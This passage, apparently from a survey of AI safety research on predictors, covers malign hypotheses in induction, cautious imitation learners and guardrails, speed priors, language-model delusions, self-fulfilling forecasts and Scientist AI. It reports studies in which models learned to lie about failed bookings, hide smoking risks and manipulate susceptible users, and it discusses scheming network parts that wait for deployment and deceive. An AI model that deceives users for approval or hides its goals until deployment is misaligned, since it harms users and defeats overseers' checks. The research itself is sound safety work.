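A bound on the inductor's total error still allows a few terrible errors. For a sequence with no randomness, the inductor loses log₂(1/p) bits each time it gives the correct next symbol a probability of p, and its total loss can never exceed 600 bits. The malign program in the example was 25 bits shorter than the true one. Suppose both have matched all the data so far and no other program has much weight. When the malign program makes a false prediction, the inductor gives the correct answer a chance of only one in 34 million, loses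 25 bits, and then discards the malign program. The bound allows 24 errors of this size, though that would take a series of malign programs, each outweighing the next by 25 bits. A single error could be disastrous if people rely on that answer to decide whether to go to war.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the error at step t of such a sequence is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. But the exceptions could include all the steps that matter.

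Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, trace this gap to the inductor's generality. Someone who estimates the bias of a coin can say how accurate the estimate should be after 100 tosses, but no useful statement of that kind holds for every computable sequence. They do prove a bound on future errors alone. Apart from a constant, it depends on the information about the truth that is still missing from the data, plus the information needed to state the record's length. If the data consist of one picture repeated forever, the original bound allows millions of errors, while the new one allows only a few after the first picture. But stating the length of a record with a billion entries typically takes about 30 bits, so the new bound still leaves room for the 25-bit error.

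### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

A predictor could avoid such errors by asking for help when its hypotheses disagree. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study a system that imitates a human demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step. Earlier theory assumed a world that restarts, as if a self-driving system got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, so in their setting a single mistake can have permanent effects.

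The imitator begins with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by their posteriors, the probabilities they have after the data so far. It shortlists each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any shortlisted hypothesis gives it.
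3. It picks an action with those probabilities. They may add up to less than 100%, and it uses the remainder as the probability of asking the demonstrator to act instead.

Only the demonstrator's own choices change the posteriors.

As an invented example, suppose a bank wants to imitate a clerk who either pays or holds each transfer. Hypothesis H is true and has a weight of 10%, while hypothesis M is malign and has a weight of 90%. On ordinary transfers, both give a 90% chance that the clerk pays. The lowest probabilities then add up to 100%, so the imitator never asks. One day a transfer arrives that would ruin the bank, and the two hypotheses disagree:

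| | Pay | Hold | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis H | 1% | 99% | – |
| Hypothesis M | 100% | 0% | – |
| A predictor that averages the two | 90.1% | 9.9% | – |
| The imitator, with α = 1% | 1% | 0% | 99% |

The clerk would also pay with 1% probability when asked, so the bank makes the payment with 1.99% probability. If the clerk holds the transfer, M drops out.

This works only if the threshold α is low enough. If α were 20%, H would miss the shortlist because its weight is only 10%, and the imitator would follow M and pay. Cohen and colleagues prove that a true hypothesis with prior weight w stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For the bank, that probability is at least 90%. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but designers don't know w, and the paper has no general method for estimating w.

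While the true hypothesis is on the shortlist, the imitator never picks an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If it asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action is therefore at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over time, so the imitator must eventually ask less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of all the query probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

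|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. They then show that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, and that impossible events stay impossible. This assumes that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and it doesn't cover the cases where the true hypothesis has left the shortlist.

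The bounds in these guarantees are far too weak to use. For 1,000 transfers at the bank, the bound on the probability of a bad event drops below 100% only if the clerk's own chance of causing it is less than about 1 in 10³⁴⁶⁰⁰.

In simulation the algorithm did much better than that. The paper's demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client request, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's bound for this case is about 10⁵⁰. But every hypothesis in the simulation described fixed habits, so the experiment tested ordinary uncertainty, not malign hypotheses that behave well for a while and then change.

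The imitator is more cautious than a system that does whatever the demonstrator would probably do. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) state the cautious principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### How often a real system would have to ask

Cohen announced the imitation result in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and Christiano objected in the comments. Suppose there are N equally likely hypotheses about a person, only one right, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. If the hypotheses disagree about every decision and each answer typically rules out only one hypothesis, the imitator has to ask every time. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴, which would make the number of queries about 30 trillion digits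 long.

Cohen agreed about the worst case but found it unrealistic. Early on, most hypotheses would fail to predict something as simple as the next paragraph a person writes, so each answer would eliminate a large share of them, until only those that predict the person well remained. The number of further queries would then depend on how much the malign hypotheses outweigh the true one, which could be far less than 1/w. Cohen also expected many malign hypotheses to deviate at the same important moments, so that one query would expose them all.

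Christiano wasn't reassured, because if the hypotheses are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising if the true one were 100 bits longer than a malign one, which would mean 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, queries. Cohen's best guess was that the true one would be shorter, because a malign hypothesis has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program's work can take more bits to describe than the whole program, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. This returns to the previous section's dispute over whether simulated reasoners can have shorter descriptions than the world they predict.

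Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested a simpler rule for yes-or-no predictions. Let ε be an upper limit on the malign hypotheses' combined prior weight, and δ a lower limit on the true one's. The designers discard every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ. The predictor gives an answer if the hypotheses in favour outweigh those against by more than ε, or if none are against. Otherwise it asks. With a margin above ε, the malign hypotheses can't have changed the answer. For hypotheses with no randomness, the number of queries is roughly

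log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

At first, each query removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each query removes at least one hypothesis, and by then only about ε/δ hypotheses can be left. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the predictor makes about 1,010 queries.

Christiano accepted this answer for people who behave deterministically and expected something like (ε/δ)² queries for people who don't. Christiano's main question was still how large ε/δ is, which nobody has measured. Christiano also noted that efficient learning algorithms tend to run only one hypothesis at a time, so comparing ε/δ of them could multiply the computation needed for every prediction. Stopping to make a query may also be unsafe in an emergency, especially if many systems do so at once. Another commenter thought most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from the exact Bayesian updating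 that these theorems assume.

### Judging harm by the worst plausible theory

A system can use the same shortlist to decide whether an action is too risky. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members have different theories about the world that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee can't underestimate the real risk if it uses the highest of its members' estimates, whereas an average can be too low if the other members underestimate the risk.

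Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 0.78%, so a guardrail that uses this average would allow the action. If α is 0.5%, theory C is on the shortlist, and the cautious guardrail blocks the action.

The paper's main bound requires α to be less than the true theory's prior weight multiplied by δ, the acceptable chance of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real risk never exceeds the highest estimate on the shortlist for any action. The bound also holds when conditions change, which matters because a malign hypothesis may not deviate for years.

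A second result covers data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. After enough data, it's sufficient to check the theory with the largest product of posterior and estimated risk (theory C in the example). However, the theorem gives no number for how much data is enough, and its assumption rules out any theory whose predictions of the data change at a chosen moment.

If the guardrail uses the highest estimate and the true theory is on the shortlist, a malign theory can't make a dangerous action look safe. It can only cause safe actions to be blocked, though this could still be a form of steering if every option except one were blocked.

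The guarantee requires the guardrail to be extremely cautious. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million. The guardrail would then block actions because of theories almost 100 million times less likely than the leading one.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions, small enough for a computer to list every theory. An agent learned which actions gave high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an "explosion" that ended the game. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the cautious guardrail performed about as well as one that simply averaged the theories,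 sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

The guardrail also has to learn what counts as harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails, after which the second theory fits better even though it is wrong. The paper suggests counting tampering with the records as harm in itself. If α is small enough, both theories will probably still be on the shortlist before the first recording failure, so the system can try to avoid ever causing one.

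The paper leaves several problems open, including how to compute the posteriors and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimates. Its bounds assume exact posteriors, while the safety bound for a trained predictor that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 does not.

### What a goal-seeking part would learn about its actions

Even if every hypothesis on the list is harmless, a part of the predictor that decides what to think about might seek influence over people to predict them better. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that this is unlikely in a system trained to imitate people. A part that pursues a goal needs some model of what its actions do, and the paper compares two candidates. In Model N, its actions affect only the calculation that produces the current prediction. In Model M, its actions change the state of a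 particular computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world.

Both models fit all past experience, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect outside the machine until it finishes. There could be exceptions, such as a calculation that makes the hardware misbehave, but Model N fits perfectly until the first one occurs. It's also simpler, so a good learner should prefer it.

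Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs an additional rule connecting each possible action to a physical change in the machine, even if the system already knows enough about Earth and its computers to predict people. That knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. To compare its options, the goal-seeking part must also work out what would happen if the computer did something else. If it used Model N instead, it could know everything about people except that its own choices can affect them. It would then resemble Byrnes's self-unaware oracle, though nobody would have to design it that way.

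The argument seems sound for a predictor that learns only from records of what people did. It's weaker when developers grade the predictor on outcomes that its forecasts affect. In the petrol example, a higher forecast made a shortage more likely. If the part assumed that its choices didn't affect the outcome, it would keep misjudging its score, and those errors would be evidence for something like Model M.

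The part's goal also matters. If its goal is only to make the current prediction accurate, a one-in-a-million chance that Model M is right offers it almost no benefit. But if its goal concerns the outside world, nothing it does under Model N affects that goal, so it might as well act as if Model M were true, however unlikely it considers Model M. Matolcsi recommended the same reasoning to people who may be living in a simulation.

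Cohen and Hutter separately address the possibility that a part of the network with such a goal could predict well during training and wait for deployment. During training, that part would be useful only for passing along the output of whichever part predicts people. A fixed connection could do that equally well, so they expect gradient descent to gradually overwrite the scheming part. They are less confident in this argument because it depends on the network's design. If the same weights both predict people and decide when to deviate, training can't simply discard the second function, although Cohen and Hutter expect it to fade. The argument also seems weaker if the scheming part does something useful, such as choosing what the network should calculate next, because training would then tend to preserve it.

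### Making long calculations costly

Unlike the universal prior, a speed prior gives slow programs less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study one that gives a string x the weight

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to do so. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as making it one bit longer.

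In the previous section's example, the malign program would lose its 25-bit advantage if it ran 34 million times as long as the true one. It seems likely to run that long, since it has to simulate another universe until its inhabitants simulate ours. The penalty for running time is fairly mild, though, at only about 40 bits for a trillion steps. The true program also simulates a universe, so both would probably lose to faster programs that predict the data by taking shortcuts.

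Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor with the speed prior can still learn. If a fast enough program can generate the sequence, the number of errors grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of observations. Like the classical bound, this limits the total number of errors but not when they occur. The speed prior is computable, unlike the universal prior, but much too slow to use in practice.

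Taylor doubts that a speed prior would exclude malign programs that only reason about simulators, since such programs can be fast. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* objected that such a program would still have to simulate the aliens to learn what message they would send. The objection is convincing for long messages, which are hard to guess exactly, but less so for a yes-or-no question, where the program only has to guess which answer the aliens would prefer.

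Penalising computation might also make deception harder for an inner optimiser. The forum post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers the argument that a deceptive system has to keep track of its developers' goal as well as its own, and that a strong penalty could prevent this extra computation. It counters that when a large model has to handle many tasks, a general system that learns how to learn may be both the simplest and the fastest solution.

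A stricter limit is to use only neural networks that never use the same weight twice. To simulate the Game of Life, such a network would have to learn separate weights for every calculation. Simulating a million cells for 1,000 steps would mean getting a billion separate updates right. A convolutional network, by contrast, applies one small set of weights at every position in an image. If it is large enough, it can simulate the game, because it needs to store the rules only once. Taylor therefore thinks that convolutional networks could have the same problem as Solomonoff induction.

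According to Taylor, Christiano considers networks without shared weights "probably benign" for this reason. Taylor suggests looking for a version of the argument that also covers networks with shared weights. These include today's language models, which apply the same weights at every position in a text and again for each new word they generate.

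## Language models as predictors

A language model begins as a predictor in the strict sense. Developers take a passage that somebody has already written. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives every possible token a probability, based on the tokens before it. The developers grade these forecasts with the logarithmic rule, so the loss on a passage x₁, x₂, … is

−Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

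In this first stage, called pretraining, the model's outputs can't change the passage. After each guess, the model continues from the real text, so a wrong guess can't make the next token easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pretraining "consequence-blind" for this reason. Training does reward calculations at one token that help predict later ones, so the model may learn to prepare for them, but this doesn't change the text.

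After pretraining, this separation weakens. The text a model generates becomes part of its own input. People ask models to continue documents whose likely authors have aims. Developers train models further on people's reactions, and some of the models' output ends up in later models' training data.

### A model that reads its own words

To write a passage, a language model draws a token at random from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts the next token from the extended text. In pretraining, each earlier token was a clue to what its author knew. The tokens the model draws provide no such clue, but it still predicts as if they did.

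In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use the term "delusions" for the errors a model makes when it treats its own guesses as evidence. In their example, a fast-food assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, and it agrees that the menu has tacos. When the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers because it takes its first guess as evidence about the menu.

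In a simple example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A model has learned from recordings of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. The model must now choose without this information, so it gives each box a 50% chance and picks box 1. Because the expert's box always held the prize in the recordings, the model then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. The model is wrongly conditioning on its own choice, which means treating the choice as evidence about where the prize is. It should treat the choice as an intervention, something set from outside and written do(box 1), which leaves the chance of a prize at 50%.

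In general, let θ be the hidden fact, a the output and o whatever the model observes next. The two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The two calculations differ only in P(a | θ), the chance that someone who knew θ would have produced a. This term belongs in the calculation when a person produced a, but not when the model did.

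Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The formulas give these chances that machine 3 is the best one:

| | Before playing | After choosing machine 3 | After it fails to pay |
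|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Intervening | 20% | 20% | 8% |

With conditioning, a losing play makes the model more confident in the machine it played. Choosing machine 3 multiplies the odds in its favour over any other machine by six, and losing only divides them by three. In one of the paper's simulated runs, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. Two of the three runs with conditioning settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs with intervention, the model was mostly playing machine 1 by the end.

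The same error could turn a chance choice of words into a confident forecast. Suppose a model gives a bank a 10% chance of failing. Well-informed analysts open their articles with a warning for 90% of the banks that will fail and 5% of those that won't. A model that imitates them opens with a warning 13.5% of the time. After writing a warning, it raises the chance of failure to 67%, though it has no new information about the bank. If depositors believe the article, it could start a run, even though neither the model nor its training selected that outcome.

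To prevent delusions, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching". The model makes its own choice, and the expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. Developers grade the model on the probability it gave to the expert's choice, and no gradient passes through the choice it made itself. This requires an expert who can respond during training. Recordings aren't enough in general, because once the model departs from what the expert did, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues consider learning from recordings alone an open problem. They expect the error to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden facts, as it would if the customer pasted in the menu. (Scientist AI also relies on interventions.)

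### Predicting writers who have goals

To predict a text well, a model has to account for what the text's author wants. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) work out what this would mean for a very capable language model that only predicts. They compare the process that collects its training text to a camera pointed at the world. A prompt is something the camera has supposedly recorded, and the model predicts what the camera would record next. They propose to get useful work from such a model by writing prompts that make a capable person, such as a safety researcher, the most likely author of the text that follows. The main danger, as with the counterfactual oracle that predicts a research report, is that the most likely author may be another AI system, possibly a hostile one.

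In one mild example, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote an article about the future of AI that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." When asked for the author's name at the start of the article, it answered "Sophia". OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people ask for better work. In 1990, a superb game of chess was most likely played by two humans, but by 2022 it was most likely played by a computer. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will solve a very hard research problem this year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligent system already exists in secret and would publish a fake solution. If someone asks the model to continue a document that presents the solution, it will assign a 91% chance that the hostile system wrote it.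 The model might imitate that system poorly, but its output could still mislead people.

Most of the paper's remedies are meant to make human authors more likely. The prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or in which a nuclear war has set back civilisation but some safety researchers have survived. Such a prompt makes future AI systems less likely, but it can't rule out one that already exists, since that system could have faked the news of the disaster. Training only on old text would help, because hostile systems were less likely to exist when it was written, but it would leave out a lot of useful data. Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach the model that its "camera" never records such text, but a hostile system could still get people to write what it wanted.

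Another idea is to split a large project into many short ones, so that each request is for work people could plausibly have done. But if each run has a chance p of imitating a hostile system, one of the first 1/p runs or so probably will. People also can't feed the results of one run into the next, because a year's research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that prompting can safely elicit only what some group of humans could conceivably have produced. They also advise against asking for more than the model can deliver, because doing so adds risk for no benefit.

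A model might also recognise that it wrote the text it is continuing. Anything it wrote next would then be a correct prediction of what it would write next. In the notation of the earlier sections, f(p) = p for every p, so accuracy can't determine what the model writes. Hubinger and colleagues hope that models will learn to continue any text as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it. This would stop the model from predicting itself, but the model would then treat its own words as someone else's, which causes the delusions that Ortega and colleagues describe.

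Language models may also make self-fulfilling forecasts. Like other past data, pretraining text gives a model no reason to use its influence or to ignore it. But the text includes people discussing how forecasts change events, and a model could learn to reason as they do. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts in which a random device has decided that nobody will read the answer, as with a counterfactual oracle. But a prompt can only supply observations, so even if it reports that the device was random, the model may find it more likely that someone tampered with it. Other AI systems might also predict the answer and act on it even if no person reads it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore favour prompts that describe a world with no powerful AI systems.

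Later evidence suggests that models are bad at predicting themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' behaviour in nine evaluations with their own predictions of it. The correlation was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect, and it rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. Asking models about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's behaviour at least as well as its own predictions did. Larger, more advanced models showed no detectable improvement specific to predicting themselves.

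This weakens the case that current models will exploit detailed knowledge of their own future outputs. But it fits the other concern in the paper, since a model that has to describe its own behaviour seems to fall back on a general idea of how AI systems behave.

### Text about AI in the training data

If a model's self-conception comes from training text about AI, changing that text should change the model's behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining several models that are small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters each. They used an AI system to help write 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of which would serve many harmful goals. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the current system's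 own values.

For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, they had language models write about 15 million documents in which AI systems in similar situations behaved well or badly. One model saw the good examples and another the bad ones, in both cases as about 1% of its training text. A third saw only ordinary web text, and a fourth saw the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. Before any further training, the models chose the harmful action this often:

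| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while the effect of the bad examples was small and did not carry over. Removing ordinary writing about AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions, which is better evidence that such writing makes models worse.

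Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had seen good examples chose the harmful action on 9% of the article questions, and the ordinary model did so on 34%. Surprisingly, the model that had seen bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. Adding good examples only in the final 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After further training, and without the special prompt, the two models chose the harmful action on 15.2% and 13.2% of questions respectively. Adding good examples lowered scores on standard tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

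The study ran each condition only once, and choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The documents also did not prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour. Another intervention did better on a related problem. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned in other ways too. Standard training then made them behave well in chats, but not when they worked as agents. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour.

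Tice and colleagues call their result self-fulfilling because training an AI system on descriptions of how AI systems behave made it behave that way. Language models had written the descriptions, so the study also shows that text from some models can change the behaviour of later ones, even when it makes up only 1% of the training data and no model selected it for its effect.

Developers collect training data from a web full of model-written text, so this text can enter the data without anyone planning it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that pretraining on such text is no longer consequence-blind. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model trained again on its own text will only confirm its delusions. This loop doesn't by itself reward a model for what it writes, and neither does retraining on outcomes that an earlier model influenced. The loop would reward a model for its text if developers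 kept the models whose text had made their successors score better.

### Training on people's reactions

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on ratings of whole answers. During this training, unlike in pretraining, the words the model chooses early in an answer affect what it has to write later, and the answer affects the person who rates it.

In 2022, Murphy and Megan looked for signs that fine-tuning makes language models plan ahead. They asked models to choose at random between two answers labelled A and B, one friendly and the other full of insults and falsehoods. Across 1,088 prompts, OpenAI's base GPT-3 models gave the two letters about equal probability, but three of four fine-tuned versions favoured the letter of the friendly answer, although the letters were harmless. This preference could have come from planning to avoid the insults. Murphy and Megan later realised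 that a model could also favour that letter simply because the other one appeared next to insults in the prompt, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found much stronger effects when they trained models directly on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After every round, training made the approved answers more likely and the disapproved ones less likely. The conversations began from about 128,000 starting points and covered four kinds of use.

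In one kind of simulated conversation, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. If the model admitted the failure, the user usually gave it a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. In another kind, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did it, the simulation gave them a good experience and they rated the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users made the harmful choice.

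This second case has the same structure as a forecaster that steers an outcome. The model's answer changed what the user did, which in turn changed the rating. But the model made no forecast, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up was unrealistic.

Another experiment tested whether manipulation would appear if most users didn't reward it. In simulated therapy sessions, only 2% of users approved when the model encouraged a harmful wish, such as using drugs. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

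The obvious remedies worked poorly. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved scores on the safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it discouraged users from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

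Since the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, the experiment can't show how often real users would do so. It shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit even a small group who do. The results also held for Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was unstable and did not produce more harm.

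It is less clear whether the models chose their answers for the effect on users. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning first, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although it sometimes openly endorsed deceiving users for the users' own benefit. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Either way, the models clearly had an incentive to influence users, because their reward depended on users' reactions.

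### Models that make forecasts

No published experiment appears to show a language model choosing its forecasts to make them come true. The experiments on user feedback show models steering people to win their approval, and the pretraining experiments show text changing the behaviour of models trained on it. Neither set of experiments tested forecasts that could change their own outcomes.

Training a model to forecast needn't give it an incentive to steer events. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Two 14-billion-parameter models wrote several forecasts for each question, using only information from before a cutoff date. The researchers ranked pairs of forecasts by how close they were to the actual outcome and trained the models to prefer the closer one. Accuracy rose by 7% to 10% compared with both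 the original models and versions trained on random outcomes. Training on settled questions can't reward steering, but ranking by closeness is flawed because it isn't a proper scoring rule. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 100% ranks above the correct forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

Models might also be biased towards their own ideas. In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs, and each model implemented its own ideas. These three models and two others then predicted how much each change would affect the program's score, given the idea and the code. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got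 the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions shared about half of their variance with the results (an R² of 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects.

The researchers tested whether models favoured their own ideas by comparing each model's optimism about an idea with that of the other four, after adjusting for how optimistic each model was in general. They found no sign of self-preference, as models rated their own ideas higher by only 0.01 standard deviations of the results (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08).

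This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it has little bearing on whether forecasts influence results. The code already existed when the models made their forecasts, and the forecasts didn't affect how it was run. A model that forecast a poor result and then wrote the code itself could make the forecast come true by writing it badly. A separate test in the study suggests that careless or unusual coding occasionally changes the result. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each carried out the same 66 ideas, the results were close for 58 but clearly different for the other eight.

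Researchers testing for influence would need to show some forecasts to people who can affect the outcome and hide others. They could then check whether the model, when told that people will read its forecasts, shifts them towards outcomes it can bring about. Such a shift would be hard to interpret in a pretrained model, which might only be imitating a human forecaster who would do the same.

Automated research may soon create such conditions without anyone planning an experiment. Bansal and colleagues suggest using models' forecasts to decide which ideas to test. Under a simple statistical assumption, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain. But researchers would then see results only for the ideas they tested. If they trained the model on those results, it would have the same incentive as the hospital's predictor to give low forecasts for promising options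 that are hard to predict.

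## Training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Scientist AI is the most complete current design for a predictor with no incentive to influence outcomes. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is developing it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version with a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. This is open to Heitzig's objection that readers live in a world where they have read the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues) instead has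 the predictor forecast what would happen after each possible answer. It also sets rules for training the predictor and proves a bound on the chance that training produces something dangerous.

### One sentence's path through the system

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. A language model trained on that statement gets better at writing what the company would write. Scientist AI's training data would instead contain the record "Company X stated on this date that its product is safe", which is true whether or not the product is safe.

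The designers call this rewriting "contextualisation". Each record becomes either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proved statement. A communication act notes that somebody said something, with the source, place and date. Most text becomes a communication act. "Hello!", for example, becomes the fact that a certain person said "Hello!". In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine a web flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model would learn to repeat it, while Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who write it.

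The truth of the company's claim becomes a hidden variable, which nobody has observed but which may help explain what people have observed. A trained component called the Explainer proposes such variables. It must propose "the product is safe" whenever a record contains that claim, and it can add others, such as "Company X is hiding a fault". The predictor then gives each a probability.

Suppose the product is an insulin pump and 80% of such pumps are safe. (All the numbers here are invented.) Companies describe 99% of safe pumps and 90% of unsafe ones as safe, so the company's statement raises the probability that its pump is safe only from 80% to 81%. A test laboratory then reports a failure, which happens with 5% of safe pumps and 70% of unsafe ones, and the probability drops to 24%.

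In general, the predictor Q tries to match the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the set of n records, and P₀ is a prior that favours causal explanations with short descriptions. No computer could calculate this exactly, so Q is a neural network that approximates it. It can answer at once, or average its answers over several sets of hidden variables that the Explainer suggests.

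This depends on the network taking "the pump is safe" to mean that the pump is safe, rather than that people say it is. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because the ordinary meaning explains the records more simply. A single fact about the pump can account for the company's statement, the laboratory's report, the injury figures and the translations of all three. They treat this as an assumption and suggest testing it with paraphrases, translations and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or a claim. The argument seems strongest where measurements regularly contradict what people say. Where nearly all the records are opinions, a variable that means "respected sources say so" might explain them just as well.

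The paper states what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and the boundary between facts and claims is not obvious. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, whereas the paper would record a published scientific theory as a claim. Most measurements also reach a developer as somebody's report. Labelling too generously lets errors into the data as facts, while being too strict leaves the network with few facts to learn from.

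### What training may and may not reward

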